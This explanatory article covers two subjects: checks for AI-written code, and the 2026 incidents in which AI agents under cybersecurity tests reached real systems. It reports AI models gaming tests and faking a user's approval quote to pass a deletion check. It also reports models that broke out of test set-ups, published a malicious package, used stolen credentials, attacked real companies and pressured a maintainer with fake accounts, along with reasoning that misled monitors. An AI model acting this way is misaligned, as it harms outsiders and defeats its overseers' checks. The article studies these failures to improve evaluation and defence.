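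In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, human engineers and AI agents separately examined the same 286 suspicious tasks, and a researcher made the final call on the agents' findings. OpenAI reports that the engineers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 for the agents and researcher. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4 percent of the whole benchmark and the agents and researcher for 4.1 percent. The AI reviewers were therefore weakest at noticing the fault that lets wrong code pass. Neither group saw tasks that the first automatic filter had missed.

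Having one model write the code, the tests and the review is riskier still. Suppose it takes "30 days after delivery" in the shop's policy to mean 30 days after purchase. It writes code that counts from purchase, writes a test that expects the same, and approves both in review because they agree. All three steps share one misreading, which is a more extreme form of the dependence that Knight and Leveson found among separate programmers. A model may also judge its own work too leniently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

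Human review also meant that a second person understood the module, a benefit that bug counts don't measure. If an AI reviewer replaces that person and the engineer who requested the code only skims it, the module can pass every check without anybody understanding it. People then can't be expected to understand the system just because it is built from small modules.

A model can treat even a requirement for human approval as another test to pass. In one case at Anthropic, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation of approval that the user had never written. The check verified only that a quotation was present. A better check would get the approval directly from the user, through a channel the model can't write to. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions.

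### Checks that are harder to game

**Hidden tests** are the simplest countermeasure. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming fell to nearly zero, because a model can't write special cases for inputs it hasn't seen. But the models also solved fewer of the original SWE-bench tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored their success on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases.

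Hidden tests are fair only if the instructions specify everything the tests check, and many SWE-Bench Pro tasks don't meet that condition. If a model can resubmit after every failure report, each report also reveals information about the tests, so a team should keep some tests out of that loop.

**Property-based tests** check a rule on inputs that a program generates, instead of checking a list of cases. For example, `decide` must refuse every order older than 30 days. The special-cased function refuses only those exactly 45 days old, so a single random order age of up to a year has a 91 percent chance of exposing it. For the seaborn function, the rule could be that removing every incomplete row beforehand must not change the result, and tests with randomly placed missing values would soon expose the faulty patch.

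Random inputs are worse at finding small mistakes. If `decide` starts refusing orders on day 30 instead of day 31, only one day in 366 gives a wrong answer, and 100 random inputs have about a 24 percent chance of including it. A thousand inputs raise the chance to about 94 percent, but testing days 30 and 31 directly is better. A rule can also be too weak. For example, a function that refuses every order would satisfy the rule about old orders.

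**Independent test authors** help only if they have independent knowledge of the right answer. In *UTBoost*, GPT-4o exposed faulty patches from some newer models, but it didn't have to judge the patches alone, because the researchers had a human solution to compare them with. New code has no such solution, so the best substitute is someone who writes the expected results from the refund policy before seeing the code, and who asks the shop what "delivery" means if the policy is unclear.

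Whoever writes the tests should also try to pass them by cheating. Anthropic had checked the computer-use tasks in its training this way, but with older models that couldn't find some of the loopholes. A later audit found that around half of those tasks rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to cheat, and the company removed them from future training until it could improve them.

**Machine-checked proofs** cover every input at once. An engineer writes a specification in formal logic, someone (or a model) writes a proof that the code meets it, and a small program checks each step. For `decide`, with $d$ as the days and $a$ as the amount, the specification could be:

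$$
\text{decide}(d,a) = \begin{cases} \text{refuse} & d > 30 \\ \text{escalate} & d \le 30,\ a > 100 \\ \text{pay} & d \le 30,\ a \le 100 \end{cases}
$$

The special-cased function can't pass, because it pays a $40 claim on day 46. The author's ability and determination make no difference, provided that the checker is sound and the author can't alter the specification. Proofs therefore suit AI-written code well, and reviewers can read the specification instead of the code. That saves a lot of time when the specification is much shorter. For example, a fast sorting program may be long and complicated, but its specification only needs to state that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input.

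If the engineer forgets the second statement, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. For `decide`, the specification is about as long as the code, so reading one instead of the other gains little. The specification also doesn't cover where $d$ comes from. If the database counts days from purchase, the proof is still valid, but the shop will refuse a refund to a customer who asks 20 days after receiving a parcel that took two weeks to arrive.

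## The 2026 cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

Testers measure how well an AI model can break into computers by giving it a capture-the-flag exercise. They invent a company, build a network for it, and hide a piece of text called the flag on one of the machines. The model works as an agent, without the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the testers depend on the rest of the set-up to keep its attacks inside the exercise.

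From July 2026, several organisations disclosed that their set-ups had failed to do this. OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, followed within two weeks, and Meta and Google reported incidents later. Anthropic and AISI then replayed parts of their recorded runs with altered information to find out how much the model itself had contributed to the incidents.

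### What each part took for granted

An outside partner built the exercises behind Anthropic's incidents. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.
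- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model lost its target, because the machine was set to switch off after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into neighbouring systems.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

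AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It carried out 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted.

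Each part of these set-ups depended on something that another part didn't provide:

| Part | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prompts | The exercise had no internet connection | The connection was open |
| Anthropic's decision to run without safeguards | Only fictional systems were in reach | Real systems were in reach too |
| The tasks | A target that stayed up and a solution inside the exercise | One of Anthropic's targets switched itself off, and AISI's tasks had no apparent solution |
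| AISI's instructions | Alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended, would keep it away from outsiders | Mythos 5 attacked one |
| The model | Whatever it found on the way to the flag belonged to the exercise | Some of it belonged to strangers |
| A monitor that reads the model's reasoning | The reasoning describes the situation correctly | The reasoning called real systems simulated |

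AISI's row is based on its own explanation, as quoted by Cyber Daily. Until then, it had not been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In Anthropic's exercises, the sentence about having no internet access stated a contract, but nothing enforced it.

Isolating the networks would have prevented Anthropic's incidents regardless of the model, as Anthropic acknowledges. The programmer Simon Willison was more surprised that AISI had no network sandbox than that its agents attacked real targets. A small change to the instructions could also help. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and gave it a permitted way to end a broken task, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. GPT-5 and o3 had also gamed far fewer impossible coding tasks when they could hand them to a person.

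But the model was at fault too. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that account in September, after concluding that the reasoning was biased and that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said.

Tests before release had given little warning. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, and in a correction dated 25 June Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk as "very low". None of those tests had given the model a cybersecurity task that both lacked an intended solution within its scope and showed mixed signs of being simulated and real.

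### Replaying the attack on the maintainer

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". To find out whether that understanding would have mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues resumed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

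An agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its history, so the harness replaces the history with a summary and the agent carries on from that. The researchers edited this summary and then did two things with it:

1. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for real people, in every version.
2. They made between 0 and 16 further edits, in steps of two and in random combinations. One edit stated that the agent was on the live public internet, another that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and another that the attack would affect real people.
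3. They let the model continue the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, 25 times at each of the nine steps. Another model made up the result of every command, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate above about 89 percent with 95 percent confidence. The count includes runs in which the model only attempted or prepared a harmful action.

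The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The direct order had a large effect where 16 edits had none, but 12 percent is still far too high a failure rate for an order to leave a stranger alone. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. The edits may have done so little partly because the summary still contained the model's own ranked list of next steps, most of which were steps in the attack.

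When the researchers ran the same comparison on other models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result partly depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

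### Why the right answer didn't predict the attack

The direct question works like a unit test. The tester chooses the input, the output is short, and the oracle is simple because the maintainer really was an uninvolved person. Mythos 5 usually passed once it had enough information. What such a test establishes is easier to see in ordinary code:

```
def would_harm_someone(situation):
    return judge_harm(situation)

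def next_action(situation):
    return best_step_towards_flag(situation)
```

The first function can be perfect and pass every test, but it doesn't affect the second, which never calls it. A reviewer would quickly notice the missing call. A neural network has no such functions or calls to inspect, so a correct answer to a test question shows that the model can make the judgment, not that it will make it, or act on it, halfway through a difficult task. In AISI's replays, models' reasoning mentioned real-world harm in 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model.

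Anthropic ran an even purer unit test on its own Mythos 5 incident. It showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding history, and asked whether the result came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted about 1 percent as real, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the remaining 27 percent.

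The comparison is a little unfair to the model. Its prompt had said that there was no internet access, and a good simulation should produce realistic results, so a careful reader who trusted the prompt would also have discounted some of the evidence. But a mistaken belief doesn't explain the results when Anthropic strengthened the signs that the target was real, at the point when the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays either way.

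The answers are also inconsistent. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of cases when Anthropic asked normally and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that no operator would read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 percent.

Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 replays with all 16 edits. The longer the attack had lasted, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. But another model, which read only the tool results, judged that they pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays, and towards one in only one replay. Mythos 5's arguments were often very weak. In 90 percent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited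 a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

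### An instruction that fades within three turns

Anthropic found two things that did stop Mythos 5. One was a line in the latest tool result stating flatly that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded its package by the original route, though in 22 percent of replays it searched for a simulated way to do so. The other was a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but its effect depended heavily on where it came:

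| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This may explain why AISI's edits had so little effect while Anthropic's single line worked. AISI placed its facts in a long summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns, whereas Anthropic's line was the last thing the model read. The experiments also differed in wording, task and measure, so position is only the most likely explanation.

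If an operator tests a correction by sending it and watching the model's next action, the correction will look effective nine times out of ten. This is weak evidence of what the model will do after several more turns of its own work, and Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

### What replay can reveal about a whole run

Replay gives testers a kind of control that unit tests of the harness lack. The Mythos 5 incident ran to 1,881 actions, and a tester who restarted it might never reach the same situation. With the recording, the tester can return to action 67 at once, change one line and run the next few turns a hundred times. The model also produced most of the recorded history itself, unlike the openings that developers script for their agents.

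Testers can also observe more, because they can stop anywhere and ask a question. They can tell typical behaviour from luck by replaying the same moment repeatedly. The internal research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped its attack, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

However, AISI's replays began when the attack on the maintainer was already under way. They measure how often the model continues an attack, which may be very different from how often it starts one. In the original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, so 25 out of 25 is not the chance that a new run ends in an attack. Replay also requires an invented environment after the restart and language models to grade the results. Anthropic has more confidence in the differences between its conditions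 than in any single percentage.

A complete transcript doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. Anthropic had the full transcripts in July and still misjudged them. It later used tools that translate the network's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning at 234 steps, and at 44 of those the tools gave a sign that it represented them as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can produce false descriptions.

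The same problem affects automatic monitors. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. AISI discovered its own incident through unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Network traffic is a better source for a checker than the model's reasoning because the model's account of events can't alter it. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

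### Newer models that recognise a test

AISI also wanted to know whether the incident was a fluke. It wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed several times at a cybersecurity task, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. It also looked at why models held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't attack |
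|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's pre-release tests had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as roughly comparable, but their results here are far apart. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its history in 153 of 200 runs. The two zeros aren't equivalent either. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked impractical, so it might well attack where the obstacles are lower.

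Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, and there are at least two explanations. Anthropic points to changes in training. In its experiments, adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not included in the training. The other explanation is that the newer models have learned to recognise when somebody is testing their alignment. That possibility came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, and much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI, but Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't separate the two explanations, and they don't claim that awareness explains the improvement.

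Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate. A model that thinks its alignment is under test may behave better than usual, but one that thinks the whole internet is fake may attack more freely, since nobody would get hurt. In Anthropic's simulated copy of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In 89 percent of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent is hard to interpret.

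Ordinary unit tests don't have this difficulty. The refund module `decide` works the same way with a test double as with the real order database. A language model can sometimes detect a simulation, and may then act differently. Better simulations would help, but a model's statement that it is in a simulation isn't strong evidence that it is. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's output includes a statement that nothing is real.

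Testers most need to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, because a model that always recognised tests but behaved the same regardless would be easy to evaluate. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum contributor cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, but gave little estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

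### Hollander's rewind, fix and check loop

The verification engineer Yoav Hollander, who helped develop coverage-driven verification for computer chips and later tested self-driving cars, has proposed a way for developers to respond to such incidents. Where replay goes back to an earlier point in one run, his loop goes back to an earlier point in training:

1. Return to the last saved version of the model from before the problem arose.
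2. Try an improvement, such as training on stories in which an AI handles this kind of situation well.
3. Check whether the improvement survives the pressure of further reinforcement learning and demanding tests.
4. Repeat until the result is good enough, then continue training and keep checking that the assumptions still hold.

Hollander acknowledges that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. He proposes that they also keep a map of situations and extend it after each failure, instead of only repairing that failure. For cybersecurity exercises, the map might record whether internet access is off, on by mistake or on deliberately, whether the task has a solution in scope, whether the prompt states the scope, and whether the model may give up. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. A team with such a map could have seen that it had no test combining an open connection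 with a task that had no solution in scope, and any combination still untested at release would count as a known risk. The map can't include a dimension that nobody has thought of, but each unexpected failure can help the team identify other situations to test.

The first step may be the hardest. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. The reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, so there was no obvious point to return to. Retraining from an early version is also expensive. Hollander suggests dividing training into phases to catch problems sooner, and testing repairs with cheaper methods before a full run.

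As with AISI's scenarios, a model may pass the check in step 3 because it recognises the test. Hollander limits the proposal to models that are already mostly aligned, and regards defending against a model that is trying to deceive its testers as a much harder problem, one of security. Recorded incidents would make good checks because their details come from real events. But once developers have trained a model on an incident, its good behaviour in a replay is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in the next incident.
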